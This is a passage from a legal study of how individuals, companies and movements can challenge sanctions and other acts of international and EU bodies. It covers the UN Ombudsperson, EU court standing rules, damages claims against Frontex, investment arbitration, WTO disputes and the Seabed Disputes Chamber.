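The figures are less impressive than they look, partly because the list counts rulings, so one dispute can appear several times. Kadi appears four times, for two judgments in the EU and one each in Turkey and the United States. Aisha Gaddafi accounts for two of the last 13 because the EU appealed against her victory. Seven more of the 13 were brought by Iranian companies. At least some of these, including Bank Mellat and the National Iranian Tanker Company, were on the EU's own sanctions list and not the UN's, so the Ombudsperson could not have helped them even with power over every UN list. Without the Iranian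 cases, and counting Gaddafi once, only five disputes remain from six years. With so few cases, the absence of al-Qaeda challenges could be partly due to chance.

The decline may have other causes. The committee added many names between 2001 and 2003, and lawsuits from that period would eventually have run out. Later additions included Islamic State commanders in Syria and Iraq, who had less to gain from a lawsuit in Luxembourg than a businessman with European bank accounts. The *Kadi* judgments may also have reduced disputes by forcing the EU to give reasons and let people respond.

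Some courts have refused to hear a case until the claimant has petitioned the Ombudsperson. This supports the idea that the office diverts cases from the courts, but it does not show that petitioners are satisfied with it, because those it turns down may be too tired or too poor to go to court afterwards. Not all courts have accepted the office as a substitute. In its 2013 *Kadi* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that the improved UN procedure still did not guarantee effective judicial protection.

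A procedure with a 70 per cent success rate probably keeps some people out of court, but these figures cannot show how many. A better test would count lawsuits by filing date and compare people on different lists who had assets in the same country.

### The campaign to cover the other lists

The UN's other lists mostly concern armed conflicts, such as those in Libya and South Sudan, and weapons programmes, such as North Korea's. Khalaf Al-Dulimi, whose listing the Swiss courts had refused to review, was on the Iraq list, so he could not use the Ombudsperson.

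A group of mostly European governments wanted the Ombudsperson to cover every sanctions list, but some permanent members of the Council opposed this. In October 2022 the Council said it intended to consider extending the Ombudsperson's role to its new Haiti sanctions. When it renewed those sanctions a year later, it mentioned only developing fair procedures, "including through the Focal Point".

The Council had practical reasons for limiting the Ombudsperson to the al-Qaeda list in 2009. That list had produced nearly all the lawsuits. In an armed conflict, governments may also want to offer a militia leader delisting in return for signing a peace agreement, and an independent official who removed the name early could take away that incentive. This concern carries some weight for militia leaders, but much less for someone the committee listed on false information. Researchers in Geneva had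 proposed separate review bodies for different kinds of sanctions, but when Council members discussed the idea in April 2022, several worried that it would create a two-tier system.

In July 2024 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2744, which Malta and the United States had drafted as a compromise. It created two tiers of review, in which the Ombudsperson would continue to handle petitions concerning the al-Qaeda list and a stronger Focal Point was to handle those concerning all the other lists.

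### What resolution 2744 promises

Under the resolution, any individual, group or company on one of the other lists may petition the new Focal Point directly or through a representative (UN Security Council, 2024). They may still go through their government. The Focal Point has up to four months to collect information from governments, UN experts and any envoys running relevant peace talks. Two months of engagement follow, which may include a meeting with the petitioner. The Focal Point can extend both periods.

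Like the Ombudsperson, the Focal Point then writes a confidential report for the committee, but it may not recommend an outcome. The report summarises the arguments and can note, for example, that the petitioner has cut ties with an armed group. The committee decides by its ordinary procedure, so one member can still block removal.

A petition may never reach the committee for a decision. After the report circulates, a committee member or another government concerned must recommend that the request proceed. If the request has not gone to the committee for a decision within two months, it counts as rejected. An earlier draft would have required a government to recommend the removal itself. Switzerland objected that this was too demanding, according to the Security Council Report briefing, and secured the softer wording, which lets a government ask for a decision without taking the petitioner's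 side.

Unsuccessful petitioners may not learn why their petitions failed. Under the resolution, the committee gives reasons only "where appropriate" and may declare them unfit for release. If it does, the petitioner receives a letter describing the process and whatever facts the Focal Point can disclose. Malta, however, told the UN Security Council that petitioners would receive the reasons for a committee's decision.

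The resolution also lets people who are not on any list write to the Focal Point if a bank has confused them with a listed person of the same name, and the Focal Point passes the complaint to the relevant committee. People could already do this for the al-Qaeda list.

Biersteker and van den Herik consider the new procedure an improvement but still below the standard of a fair review, because the Focal Point can neither decide nor recommend. They suggest writing the reports so that the logical conclusion is obvious, and ensuring that every petition reaches a decision. They also worry that governments might come to see this weaker procedure as normal, since the Focal Point covers fourteen sets of sanctions and the Ombudsperson only one. If the Council ever ended the al-Qaeda sanctions, the Ombudsperson's stronger procedure would end with them.

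### A post without an occupant

The resolution gave the UN Secretary-General three months to appoint the new Focal Point in consultation with a working group of all the Council's members, which acts by consensus. In November 2024 the UN Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions still expected an appointment by the end of that year (*Proposed programme budget for 2025*, 2024). The Secretary-General had requested 793,100 dollars to run the office in 2025. The old Focal Point was a single post that cost about 229,700 dollars a year.

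On 22 December 2025, eleven European governments complained that the post had still not been filled after more than sixteen months (Permanent Mission of Switzerland to the United Nations, *Annual Open Briefing*, 2025). The working group had agreed on guidelines for the job but not on who should do it. In a March 2026 article, Biersteker and van den Herik attributed the delay largely to disagreements among the permanent members. The post appears to have remained vacant since.

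The vacancy in the post of Focal Point has left newer petitioners worse off than those who applied before the reform. Petitions submitted before 19 July 2024 continue under the 2006 rules. Later petitions fall under the new procedure, which will apply only once there is a new Focal Point, according to the United Nations' *Procedures for delisting*. Until then, a person who wants to be removed from the Libya or South Sudan list can ask a government to take up the case, as in 2002.

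Even a government willing to help may find the committee barely functioning. The chair of a sanctions committee manages its listing and delisting requests, and in 2026 the Council could not agree on chairs for any of these committees. According to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the Council's monthly presidents stepped in for urgent tasks, generally processing proposals for new listings and requests for exemptions. The forecast does not mention delisting requests among these tasks. The deadlock was in its eighth month on 19 August 2026 (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*).

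It arose from a dispute over Iran. France, the United Kingdom and the United States say that the UN's old sanctions on Iran came back into force in 2025. China and Russia reject this and do not recognise the committee in charge of the sanctions. An Iranian company on the sanctions list may therefore have its money frozen in Paris or London. Removing the company from the list would require the unanimous agreement of the committee's members, who include China and Russia.

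## The European Union's courts, where the enforcing body itself can be sued

A company on the European Union's own sanctions list can sue the EU, but nobody on a UN sanctions list can sue the Security Council. Of the EU's two courts in Luxembourg, the General Court hears claims by people and companies first, and the Court of Justice decides appeals on points of law. Yassin Abdullah Kadi won in these courts when he challenged the EU's freeze on his assets.

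Claimants mainly use two kinds of action. Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, they can ask the judges to annul an EU act, and under Articles 268 and 340 they can seek damages. Most people find it much harder to get a hearing for an annulment claim than for a damages claim, though damages claims are harder to prove.

### Who may ask for annulment

A claimant can bring an annulment action against an EU institution, such as the Commission or the Council, or against an agency such as Frontex, which helps national authorities guard the EU's external borders. The challenged act must be intended to have legal effects. A decision to freeze an account qualifies, but turning back a boat at sea generally does not. The claimant usually has two months to sue and must show that the EU lacked the power to adopt the act, misused its power, or broke a procedural rule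 or a higher rule of law.

Member states, the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission can challenge any such act without showing that it affects them. Governments use this right freely and often lose. In September 2026 an EU court dismissed Hungary's challenge to aid for Ukraine funded from frozen Russian assets, according to Euronews' *EU court dismisses Hungary's challenge to Russian asset aid* (2026). The European Central Bank and two other EU bodies can sue only to protect their own powers.

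Everyone else, including regional governments, needs a closer link to the act. A company can challenge a fine addressed to it. Anyone the act is not addressed to must normally show that it concerns them both directly and individually. Direct concern means that the act changes their legal position and leaves the authorities no real choice in how they apply it. Most claimants fail to show individual concern.

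### The Plaumann test

The test for individual concern comes from a 1963 Court of Justice judgment in a case brought by Plaumann, a Hamburg importer. The company was challenging the Commission's refusal in 1962 to let Germany cut the customs duty on clementines from outside the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, from 13 to 10 per cent. The Court held that Plaumann had to show the decision affected it because of attributes "peculiar to" it or circumstances that set it apart from everyone else. Anyone could start importing clementines at any time, so Plaumann was not individually concerned, regardless of how much duty it paid.

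Suppose the EU bans a heating fuel and a million households each have to spend 200 euros on a new burner, for a total of 200 million euros. Anyone could have bought that kind of heater, so the ban affects each household only as a member of an open group. None of them is individually concerned, so under this test none can challenge the ban. Now suppose the EU cancels the import licences that 27 firms had applied for by the previous Friday, costing each firm 5,000 euros. All 27 can sue, because nobody can join the group after the deadline and the EU could have found out exactly who was in it. The households' total loss is almost 1,500 times the firms' total loss of 135,000 euros.

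Members of a small group can fail the test too. In 1983 the Court refused to hear a challenge by Spijker Kwasten, a Dutch firm that was apparently the only importer affected by a ban on Chinese brushes, because other traders could have entered the business. The Spanish winemaker Codorníu passed the test in 1994. It had used the word "crémant" in a trademark since 1924, and an EU regulation reserved the word for wines from France and Luxembourg. Losing the right to use its trademark set Codorníu apart from other producers.

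The test is hard to meet when many people share the harm, as with climate change. In 2021 the Court rejected a challenge to the EU's emissions targets by families from several countries and an association of young Sámi. They argued that climate change harmed each of them in a different way. The judges replied that it affects everyone in one way or another, so those differences did not make the claimants individually concerned. The association's claim failed too, because an association can normally sue for its members only if they could sue themselves. The European Court of Human Rights later took a more generous approach to associations in its Swiss climate case.

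Francis Jacobs criticised the test in 2002. He was then an advocate general, an official who gives the judges an independent opinion. He pointed out that the more people a measure affects, the less likely it is that any of them can challenge it. He proposed allowing a challenge from anyone whose interests the measure substantially harmed.

### National courts and the 2009 change

The Court of Justice refused to change the test. It held that EU law already offered a complete set of remedies, and that only the member states could relax the test, by amending the treaty. Someone who cannot sue in Luxembourg can challenge an EU act in a national court when national authorities apply it. A national judge who thinks the act is invalid may not declare it so, but must refer the question to the Court of Justice. The Russian oil company Rosneft challenged EU sanctions this way through the High Court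 in London, but lost in 2017.

This answer is convincing only where a national authority has made a decision that the person can challenge. The French fishing company Jégo-Quéré objected to an EU rule on the mesh size of nets, which applied to its boats without any national decision. It might have had to fish with illegal nets and wait to be prosecuted before a French judge could hear its objection. In 2002 the lower EU court allowed the company to sue because it thought that nobody should have to break a law to challenge it. The Court of Justice overturned that ruling in 2004.

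The national route also carries a risk. Since a 1994 case about a German textile firm, anyone who clearly could have challenged an EU act in Luxembourg but missed the two-month deadline cannot later challenge it in a national court. A cautious company with uncertain standing may therefore have to sue in Luxembourg first.

The Treaty of Lisbon relaxed the conditions in December 2009. People and companies no longer have to show individual concern when they challenge a "regulatory act" that concerns them directly and needs no implementing measures. A private Montessori school in Italy used this provision to challenge a Commission decision that excused Italy from recovering unlawful property tax relief from competing schools run by religious bodies. In 2018 the Court of Justice accepted that the school had standing and ruled largely in its favour.

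However, the treaty does not define a regulatory act. Inuit organisations and seal hunters tried to challenge the EU's ban on seal products, and in 2013 the Court held that the term does not cover legislation. If the Commission banned the heating fuel in the earlier example by a regulation that needed no further measures, a household might now be able to sue, but if the Parliament and the Council passed the same ban as a law, the household would still have to meet the Plaumann test. An elected parliament's approval gives judges a reason to be cautious about overturning a law, but a weaker reason to refuse to hear the people affected.

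### A foreign state and a movement without a state

Article 263 lets any "natural or legal person" sue if they meet the other conditions, and the Court has interpreted "legal person" broadly. In 2017 the EU banned the supply to Venezuela of equipment that its government might use for repression or surveillance. Venezuela asked the General Court to annul the ban, but the court agreed with the Council that the measures did not directly concern the country.

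In June 2021 the Court of Justice reversed that decision. It also held that a foreign state is a legal person under Article 263, because nothing in the article excludes one and the EU's commitment to the rule of law supports letting it sue. This right did not depend on whether Venezuela would let the EU sue in Venezuelan courts. The ban was addressed to suppliers in the EU, but it directly concerned Venezuela because it stopped the country from buying the goods. Venezuela did not have to show individual concern, because the ban was a regulatory act that needed no implementing measures. Venezuela lost on the merits in the General Court in September 2023, but it got a judicial hearing against the sanctioning body, which no state under UN sanctions can demand.

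The Front Polisario, a movement that seeks self-determination for Western Sahara, challenged a trade agreement between the EU and Morocco, which controls most of the territory. In 2016 the Court of Justice dismissed the case because the agreement did not legally apply to Western Sahara and so did not concern the movement. The EU and Morocco then expressly extended trade preferences to goods from the territory, and the Front Polisario sued again.

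This time the movement won. In October 2024 the Court held that the movement could sue for the people of Western Sahara because it represented them in the UN-led talks on the territory's future, even though no country's law gave it legal personality. The judges also found that this people had not consented to the agreement. The Commission had consulted the territory's current inhabitants, but many of them do not belong to the people with the right to self-determination, and much of that people lives in exile.

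The Court kept the trade preferences in force for another twelve months to avoid disruption. In October 2025 the EU and Morocco signed, without the Front Polisario's agreement, a new arrangement that again covered Western Sahara. So the movement's right to sue did not get it a place in the negotiations.

### Damages

A person can claim damages from the EU without being individually concerned. In principle, each of the million households could bring a claim, usually within five years. Each household would have to prove that the EU committed a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to give rights to individuals, that the household suffered actual damage, and that the breach directly caused it. An error alone is often not serious enough.

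An action for damages in the EU courts can bring compensation, which a successful petition to the UN Ombudsperson cannot. Safa Nicu Sepahan, an Iranian company that the EU had wrongly put on its sanctions list, received 50,000 euros for the harm to its reputation. The Court of Justice upheld the award in 2017.

Damages are also the main remedy for physical harm at the border, where there may be no legal act to annul. Eurojus' *The Luxembourg Showdown* explains that campaigners turned to damages claims against Frontex after other kinds of action had repeatedly failed. The Court of Justice ruled on two of these claims on 18 December 2025.

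### The family put on a flight to Turkey

The first case began when two Syrian Kurdish parents and their four children reached the Greek island of Milos on 9 October 2016. They told the authorities they wanted to apply for asylum. Eleven days after arriving, they were flown to Turkey in a return operation coordinated by Frontex. According to Eurojus, they had believed they were going to Athens. They later fled to Iraq, fearing that Turkey would send them back to Syria.

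In 2021 the family claimed about 136,000 euros from Frontex for their costs and suffering. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *WS and Others v Frontex* (2025) describes why the General Court dismissed the claim in 2023. The General Court reasoned that Frontex had not caused the harm, because it supplied technical help while only member states decide who receives asylum and who must leave. It also held that Greece alone was responsible for what happened on the flight, and that the family had chosen to go to Iraq.

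The Grand Chamber, which hears the Court of Justice's most important cases, disagreed on all these points. It held that Frontex had a duty to check that everyone on the flight was the subject of a written return decision, though it did not have to judge whether Greece's decisions were right. Greece had given Frontex only a list of people who had not applied for asylum, which did not show that any return decisions existed. The judges also held that Greece's responsibility for the flight did not rule out Frontex's.

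The Court then changed how judges should treat a victim's later choices. An experienced company may have to act entirely rationally to keep its claim, but the Court would not expect that of refugees facing unforeseeable danger. The family's flight to Iraq would not break the chain of causation if it was a reasonable response to their situation, even if they had other options.

The family has not yet won compensation. The Court of Justice sent the case back to the General Court, which must decide whether Frontex broke its duties and whether any breach caused the harm. The Grand Chamber warned that a failure to check for return decisions would not by itself prove causation.

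### Alaa Hamoudi's evidence

Alaa Hamoudi, another Syrian, says he landed on the Greek island of Samos with 21 other people on 28 April 2020. By his account, police took their phones and drove them back to the beach, and the authorities put them out to sea on a raft without an engine. The Turkish coast guard picked them up the next day. He says a Frontex surveillance aircraft flew over them twice. He claimed 500,000 euros from Frontex.

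His evidence was his own statement, an article by the investigative group Bellingcat and four screenshots from its videos. He also asked the General Court to order Frontex to produce documents, but the court did not act on that request. It dismissed the claim in December 2023 because he had not conclusively proved that he was there.

On Hamoudi's appeal, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) held that this standard was too high. People whose phones the police have taken can hardly document what happens to them, whereas Frontex was running two operations in the area and probably had relevant information. Demanding conclusive proof could give the agency immunity in practice. Claimants like Hamoudi need only provide prima facie evidence, meaning an account detailed, specific and consistent enough to call for an investigation. His statement and the article met that standard, so the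 General Court had to obtain the relevant information from Frontex.

The judgment made it easier to prove that the expulsion happened and that Hamoudi was present, but he still has to show a serious breach by Frontex and a causal link. *Restoring the Equality of Arms in Pushback Litigation* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), written by staff of the organisation that represented him, calls the ruling an important win but says it is still unclear whether a statement would be enough without outside evidence. This matters because most people expelled at sea will not have a press investigation to support them.

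*The 2026 Recast Proposal for Frontex Regulation* (Salzano, 2026) still listed both cases as pending almost a year after the judgments. The General Court must follow the Court of Justice on the law, but it will decide the facts itself. The European Commission has proposed expanding Frontex's standing corps to 17,500 staff by 2034 and giving the agency a central role in returns.

Another pending case may show how far the new approach extends. A Sudanese asylum seeker in Libya, known as FM, has brought a third type of action, for failure to act. He wants the General Court to declare that Frontex acted unlawfully by continuing to share the locations of migrant boats with Libyan authorities. Verfassungsblog's *Frontex Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that in April 2025 the court declined to dismiss the case at the outset and postponed its decision on admissibility. *EU officials meet to strengthen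 border agency as activists sue* (Mcneil, 2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 activists presented what they described as new evidence that Frontex gives such data to Libya's coast guard.

Verfassungsblog argues that the *Hamoudi* ruling should help FM, because Frontex holds the flight records and messages that would show what it shared. It acknowledges that judges might still demand proof linking a particular transmission to harm that FM himself suffered. Such proof would be very difficult to provide, because he has not yet tried to cross the sea.

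### When an agency and a member state act together

The Syrian family had to pursue Greece and Frontex separately for the same flight, because the EU's courts cannot order Greece to pay damages and national courts cannot order Frontex to. The family also complained against Greece to the European Court of Human Rights. Greece settled that case in 2023, agreeing to pay each family member 12,500 euros, or 75,000 in total, plus 1,500 for costs.

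Victims of a joint operation may not know which party harmed them. Joint and several liability lets them recover the full amount from either party, and the two then divide the cost between themselves. In March 2024 the Court of Justice applied this rule to Europol, the EU's police agency. Private messages from the phones of Marian Kočner, a Slovak businessman, had reached the press after both Europol and the Slovak police had handled the data. Kočner did not have to prove which of them had leaked the messages, and Europol had to pay him 2,000 euros.

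Europol's founding regulation specifically provides for this kind of liability. The Syrian family argued that the rules on Frontex did too, but the Court refused to consider the point because the family had not raised it in the lower court. So it is still uncertain whether Frontex could have to pay for a national border guard's share of the harm. The regulation in force at the time made the host state liable for damage caused by border guards deployed in joint teams, which gives Frontex an argument that it should pay only for its own failings.

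### Frontex's own complaints procedure

Anyone who believes that staff in a Frontex operation have violated their rights can complain to the agency in writing, or have someone do so for them. The agency's fundamental rights officer decides whether the complaint is admissible and forwards it to the executive director. If it concerns a national officer, it also goes to that officer's government. A claimant does not have to use this procedure before going to court.

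The Syrian family complained in January 2017, and again in 2018 about how Frontex was handling the first complaint. The fundamental rights officer waited for an internal investigation by the Greek police, who closed it in 2019 and refused to share their report because it was confidential. The officer closed both complaints in October 2020 with a report that the family said ignored Frontex's role in the flight.

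In its 2025 judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union noted that the officer works independently but within Frontex, and that the procedure does not guarantee the safeguards of a court. It also held that a damages claim could include the cost of a lawyer for such a complaint. The lower court had treated hiring a lawyer as the family's own choice.

The European Ombudsman's *How the European Border and Coast Guard Agency (Frontex) deals with complaints* describes an inquiry that also found delays. Frontex's fundamental rights officer has since proposed sending complaints about national authorities directly to national complaints bodies. The proposal stalled after some member states' representatives on the agency's management board objected, according to eucrim's *Annual Report 2025*, which summarises a report by Frontex's advisory forum on fundamental rights. The governments whose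 officers many complaints concern therefore have a say in how the procedure works.

Frontex's executive director must suspend or end an operation if there are serious or persistent rights violations. Frontex (2026) reported the forum's finding that the director did not use this power in 2025. The forum still heard allegations of serious violations that year, particularly in Greece, Bulgaria and Serbia, so the lack of suspensions does not show that operations were free of them.

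### Police and military missions abroad

The EU's missions abroad are harder to sue than Frontex because they belong to its common foreign and security policy, over which the EU's courts have little power except to review sanctions against people and companies. Two claimants known as KS and KD tested that limit. They complained that EULEX, the EU's police and justice mission in Kosovo since 2008, had not properly investigated the killings and disappearances of members of their families there in 1999.

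A human rights panel that the EU had set up for its EULEX mission agreed with KS and KD that the mission had violated their rights. But the panel could only make recommendations, and it later closed their cases although EULEX had not fully carried out those recommendations. KS and KD sued the Council, the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service for damages. The General Court held that it had no jurisdiction.

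In September 2024 the Court of Justice partly reversed this decision. It held that judges may not review political or strategic choices in foreign policy, but may review acts and omissions not directly related to those choices. The General Court could therefore consider how EULEX chose its investigators, and whether the panel should have had enforcement powers and offered legal aid. It could not consider the resources that governments had given the mission or their decision to end its power to investigate cases itself.

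Tamara Ćapeta, the advocate general in the case, had proposed letting the courts hear all claims that a foreign policy measure violated fundamental rights. The Court's narrower approach leaves governments free to make strategic decisions, but it may be hard to apply. If EULEX failed to investigate a murder because it had too few detectives, a court may have to decide whether the mission recruited badly or the governments gave it too little money.

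## Companies as claimants

Bosphorus Airways and the companies on the EU's sanctions list sued in courts that also hear cases from individuals. States have created other routes mainly for businesses. A foreign investor can often sue the state where it invested, and a company exploring the deep seabed can sue the international body that regulates it. But an exporter facing an unlawful trade barrier has to persuade a government to bring the case, and the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the owner of a chemical plant no claim against the international inspectors who visit the plant.

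### Suing a state under an investment treaty

In an investment treaty, states promise to protect each other's investors, for example by paying compensation if they take an investor's property. In most of these treaties, each state also consents in advance to arbitration with any investor from the other country. The investor accepts this offer by filing a claim. The investor does not need its own government's permission, and most treaties do not require it to pursue every remedy available in the host state first.

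Many claims go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), which governments set up at the World Bank under a 1965 convention to give investors a remedy that did not depend on diplomatic protection. Article 27 bars an investor's government from taking up a dispute that the investor and a state have agreed to arbitrate, unless the state fails to comply with the award. Most investment treaties also count shares as an investment, so shareholders can bring the kind of claim that failed in *Barcelona Traction*.

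A Hong Kong company was the first investor to win an ICSID case under a treaty. It had lost its shrimp farm in Sri Lanka during a military operation against rebels in 1987. The company could not prove whether soldiers or rebels had destroyed the farm, but in 1990 the tribunal awarded it 460,000 dollars because Sri Lanka had failed to take reasonable precautions to protect the farm. Relatives of people killed in such an operation could not have brought a claim under the treaty, which protected only investments.

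A case begins with a letter to the state and a period for negotiation, often six months. If the two sides do not settle, the investor files a request, which ICSID registers unless it is plainly outside the centre's jurisdiction. Each side normally appoints one arbitrator, and the two sides agree on a third. The tribunal decides whether it has jurisdiction, whether the state broke the treaty and, if so, how much it owes, sometimes in separate stages. If the state loses, the tribunal usually awards money and leaves the disputed law in force.

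The loser cannot appeal, but it can ask a new committee to annul the award on a few grounds, such as a serious departure from a basic rule of procedure. Every state that has joined the ICSID convention must treat an order to pay as a final judgment of its own courts. The World Bank's *Reaching Further, Working Closer* gives the average length of an ICSID case as 47 months from registration to conclusion.

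According to HSF Kramer's *ICSID Caseload Statistics 2026* (2026), the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID) had registered 1,118 cases by 30 June 2026, including 60 in the previous twelve months. It administered 363 cases in that year, more than in any previous year. Oil, gas and mining accounted for 43 per cent of the new cases.

Investors often lose. Tribunals upheld at least part of the claim in 37 per cent of the cases they decided that year, down from 57 per cent the year before. They awarded no damages in 70 per cent of decided cases, compared with an average of 55 per cent over the centre's history. Tribunals decide so few cases a year that these percentages can swing widely.

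### Philip Morris moves its Australian business

Each investment treaty protects only investors from particular places, so a company with subsidiaries in many countries may be able to choose which one to use. In April 2010 Australia announced that cigarettes would have to be sold in plain packets without logos. Philip Morris, an American tobacco group, owned its Australian business through a Swiss company. Australia had no investment treaty with Switzerland, and its trade agreement with the United States did not let investors sue.

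Australia had an investment treaty with Hong Kong. In February 2011 the Philip Morris group transferred its Australian business to its Hong Kong subsidiary, Philip Morris Asia. The subsidiary gave notice of a claim in June and began arbitration on 21 November, the day the Australian parliament passed the tobacco packaging law. It argued that the law had taken the value of its trademarks without compensation. The case was heard under the United Nations' arbitration rules, outside ICSID.

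In December 2015 the three arbitrators unanimously declined to hear the claim because they considered it an abuse of rights. They accepted that a company may arrange its ownership to gain a treaty's protection against possible future disputes. But they held that a restructuring is abusive if the company can already foresee a particular dispute and restructures mainly to bring it to arbitration. By February 2011 the government had been promising plain packaging for ten months. Philip Morris Asia said that the transfer had other business purposes and that it had controlled the Australian company for years, but the tribunal found too little evidence for either argument.

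A company that had reorganised before April 2010 might therefore have got a hearing. The ruling penalises firms that reorganise late, which large groups with good lawyers can avoid doing. Although Australia won, the tribunal ordered Philip Morris Asia to cover only half of the government's costs, leaving taxpayers to pay about 12 million Australian dollars. No tribunal ever ruled on whether the packaging law had broken the treaty.

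### Trade disputes, which only governments can bring

Several governments also challenged Australia's plain packaging at the World Trade Organization (WTO), where only members can bring or face a complaint. The members are states, the EU and a few separate customs territories such as Hong Kong. Tobacco companies could not file a complaint, but they reportedly helped some of the governments pay their legal costs. Australia won that dispute too.

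Companies often do much of the work in a WTO case. In May 1995, the American film manufacturer Kodak complained to the US government that Japan had helped Kodak's rival Fuji keep foreign film out of Japanese shops. Kodak used Section 301 of the US Trade Act, which lets a company petition the government to investigate foreign trade barriers. The EU has a similar procedure. Kodak's lawyers wrote a long report on how Fuji dominated the wholesalers, and Fuji's lawyers replied with several hundred pages of their own.

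The United States took Kodak's complaint against Japan to the WTO in 1996. It mainly argued that Japan's rules on wholesalers, large shops and sales promotions, even if lawful, had deprived American exporters of the benefit they expected when Japan cut its tariffs on film. In 1998 a WTO panel, which rules on a case before any appeal, found that the United States had not proved this. The United States chose not to appeal, and Kodak could not appeal by itself.

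A company gets no compensation even when its government wins. The losing country is supposed to change its rules for the future. If it does not, the WTO can let the winner raise tariffs on the loser's goods, and those tariffs may fall on businesses that had nothing to do with the dispute. In 1999, after the EU failed to correct its rules on banana imports, the United States imposed 100 per cent duties on a range of European products, including industrial batteries. FIAMM, an Italian battery manufacturer, could not complain at the WTO because the United States had permission to retaliate. It sued the EU for damages instead, and the Court of Justice dismissed that claim in 2008.

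Appeals from WTO panels go to the Appellate Body, which should have seven members and needs three to hear a case. The United States has blocked new appointments since 2017, complaining that the body had exceeded its powers. Since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear new appeals. Its last member left in November 2020, and it still appears to be empty.

WTO panels still hear cases, but a government that loses can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members. A panel's decision does not take effect while an appeal is pending, so the appeal blocks it indefinitely. Indonesia did this in December 2022 after losing a case the EU brought over Indonesia's ban on nickel ore exports. More than fifty WTO members, including the EU, China and Japan, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not. A manufacturer harmed by a trade barrier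 therefore needs a government that is willing to sue and a respondent that will accept an unfavourable ruling.

### Suing the International Seabed Authority

The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention calls the seabed beyond national jurisdiction "the Area" and treats its minerals as the common heritage of humankind. The International Seabed Authority (ISA), based in Jamaica, manages them. A company that wants to explore there needs a contract with the ISA and the sponsorship of a state that belongs to the convention. A company with both can sue the ISA in the Seabed Disputes Chamber, which consists of eleven judges within the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg.

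Under Article 187, the chamber can hear disputes about the contract and about acts of the ISA that relate to activities in the Area and directly affect the contractor's legitimate interests. It can also hear a complaint from a sponsored company to which the ISA has refused a contract. Article 188 lets either party take a dispute about the meaning of a contract to commercial arbitration, but the arbitrators must refer any question about the convention back to the chamber. Article 190 entitles the sponsoring state to take part in its company's case.

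Under Article 189, the judges may not review how the ISA uses its discretionary powers, substitute their own discretion for the ISA's, or declare its regulations invalid. They can decide whether the ISA broke its obligations in applying a rule to a particular contractor and whether it exceeded or misused its powers, and they can award damages.

No contractor used this route until June 2026. The first two cases came from subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that hopes to mine nickel- and cobalt-rich nodules in the Pacific. One subsidiary, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), has held an exploration contract sponsored by Nauru since 2011. Tonga sponsors the other, Tonga Offshore Mining.

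In April 2025, before the ISA had finished its rules for commercial mining, President Trump ordered American agencies to speed up seabed mining under US law. Another subsidiary, TMC USA, then applied for American permits covering many of the same areas, as Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) describes. The ISA could not take the United States to the chamber because the country is not a party to the convention, but it had contracts with TMC USA's two sister companies.

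In July 2025 the ISA's 36-member Council asked for an inquiry into whether any contractors were at risk of breaking their obligations. All 21 contractors replied that they had nothing to report. In March 2026 the ISA told NORI that it needed "specific attention" and asked whether it had helped anyone claim part of the Area outside the convention, or had shared its exploration data. NORI asked for the legal and factual basis of these questions. It got no substantive answer and sued on 5 June, complaining that the ISA had denied it due process.

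NORI also asked the chamber to suspend the inquiry until the case ended. ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026) records the arguments about Article 189. The ISA said that the convention's drafters had wanted to keep judges from micromanaging it, and that it had discretion over what to ask a contractor. NORI replied that the ISA could decide whether to investigate but had no discretion to investigate unfairly.

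On 18 July 2026 the judges unanimously but provisionally accepted NORI's distinction. They ordered the ISA to follow due process and to explain its procedure and questions well enough for NORI to respond meaningfully, but they did not suspend the inquiry. In their view, a company that loses its chance to take part in a decision cannot ordinarily get it back later, and money may not make up for the loss.

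EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) calls this the first judicial examination of the limits of the ISA's discretion. It was a fairly easy case, because the Council had itself demanded due process and the ISA did not dispute that NORI was entitled to it. The distinction between a decision and the way the ISA reached it will be harder to apply if a contractor claims, for example, that the ISA gave inadequate reasons for cancelling its contract, because the chamber would have to look closely at the decision to judge whether the reasons were adequate.

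NORI's contract was due to expire four days after the order. On 20 July the Council extended the contract for five years (International Seabed Authority, 2026). Many members stressed that the inquiry and the extension were separate matters, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026). DSCC (2026), a coalition of conservation groups, asked whether the Council had had enough time to consider the order, issued on a Saturday, before voting on the Monday.

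NORI therefore kept its exclusive rights under the international system while its sister company sought permission to mine outside it. The group expects an American decision by mid-December 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). The two lawsuits appear to be pending, and the chamber has not yet ruled on their merits.

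### Chemical plants under international inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 gives companies much less scope to bring complaints. Ordinary factories make chemicals that could also be used in weapons, so member states declare these plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends inspectors to check them. The inspectors may examine records and equipment and, under certain conditions, take samples. If an inspector passed a production method to a competitor, the plant's owner could lose a great deal of money.

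The owner of a chemical plant is not a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention and cannot bring a claim under it. The owner deals mainly with its government, which negotiates access to the plant with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and can help protect trade secrets during a visit. If the owner suspects a leak, it must ask the government to raise the matter. The OPCW's director-general must investigate when a state makes such an allegation, and can discipline staff or, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution.

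The convention also provides for a commission to settle disputes about confidentiality. Its members come from the OPCW's member states, and it considers breaches "involving both a State Party and the Organization". A company cannot file a case there, and no state appears to have filed one. Even a successful case might bring the owner little, because the convention says that the OPCW is not liable for breaches of confidentiality by its staff.

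National law can give companies some protection. A 1998 US statute allows companies to sue the American government for certain losses that the inspectors cause, and makes it government policy to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The company therefore does not have to sue an international organisation, but a plant in a country without such a law lacks this protection.

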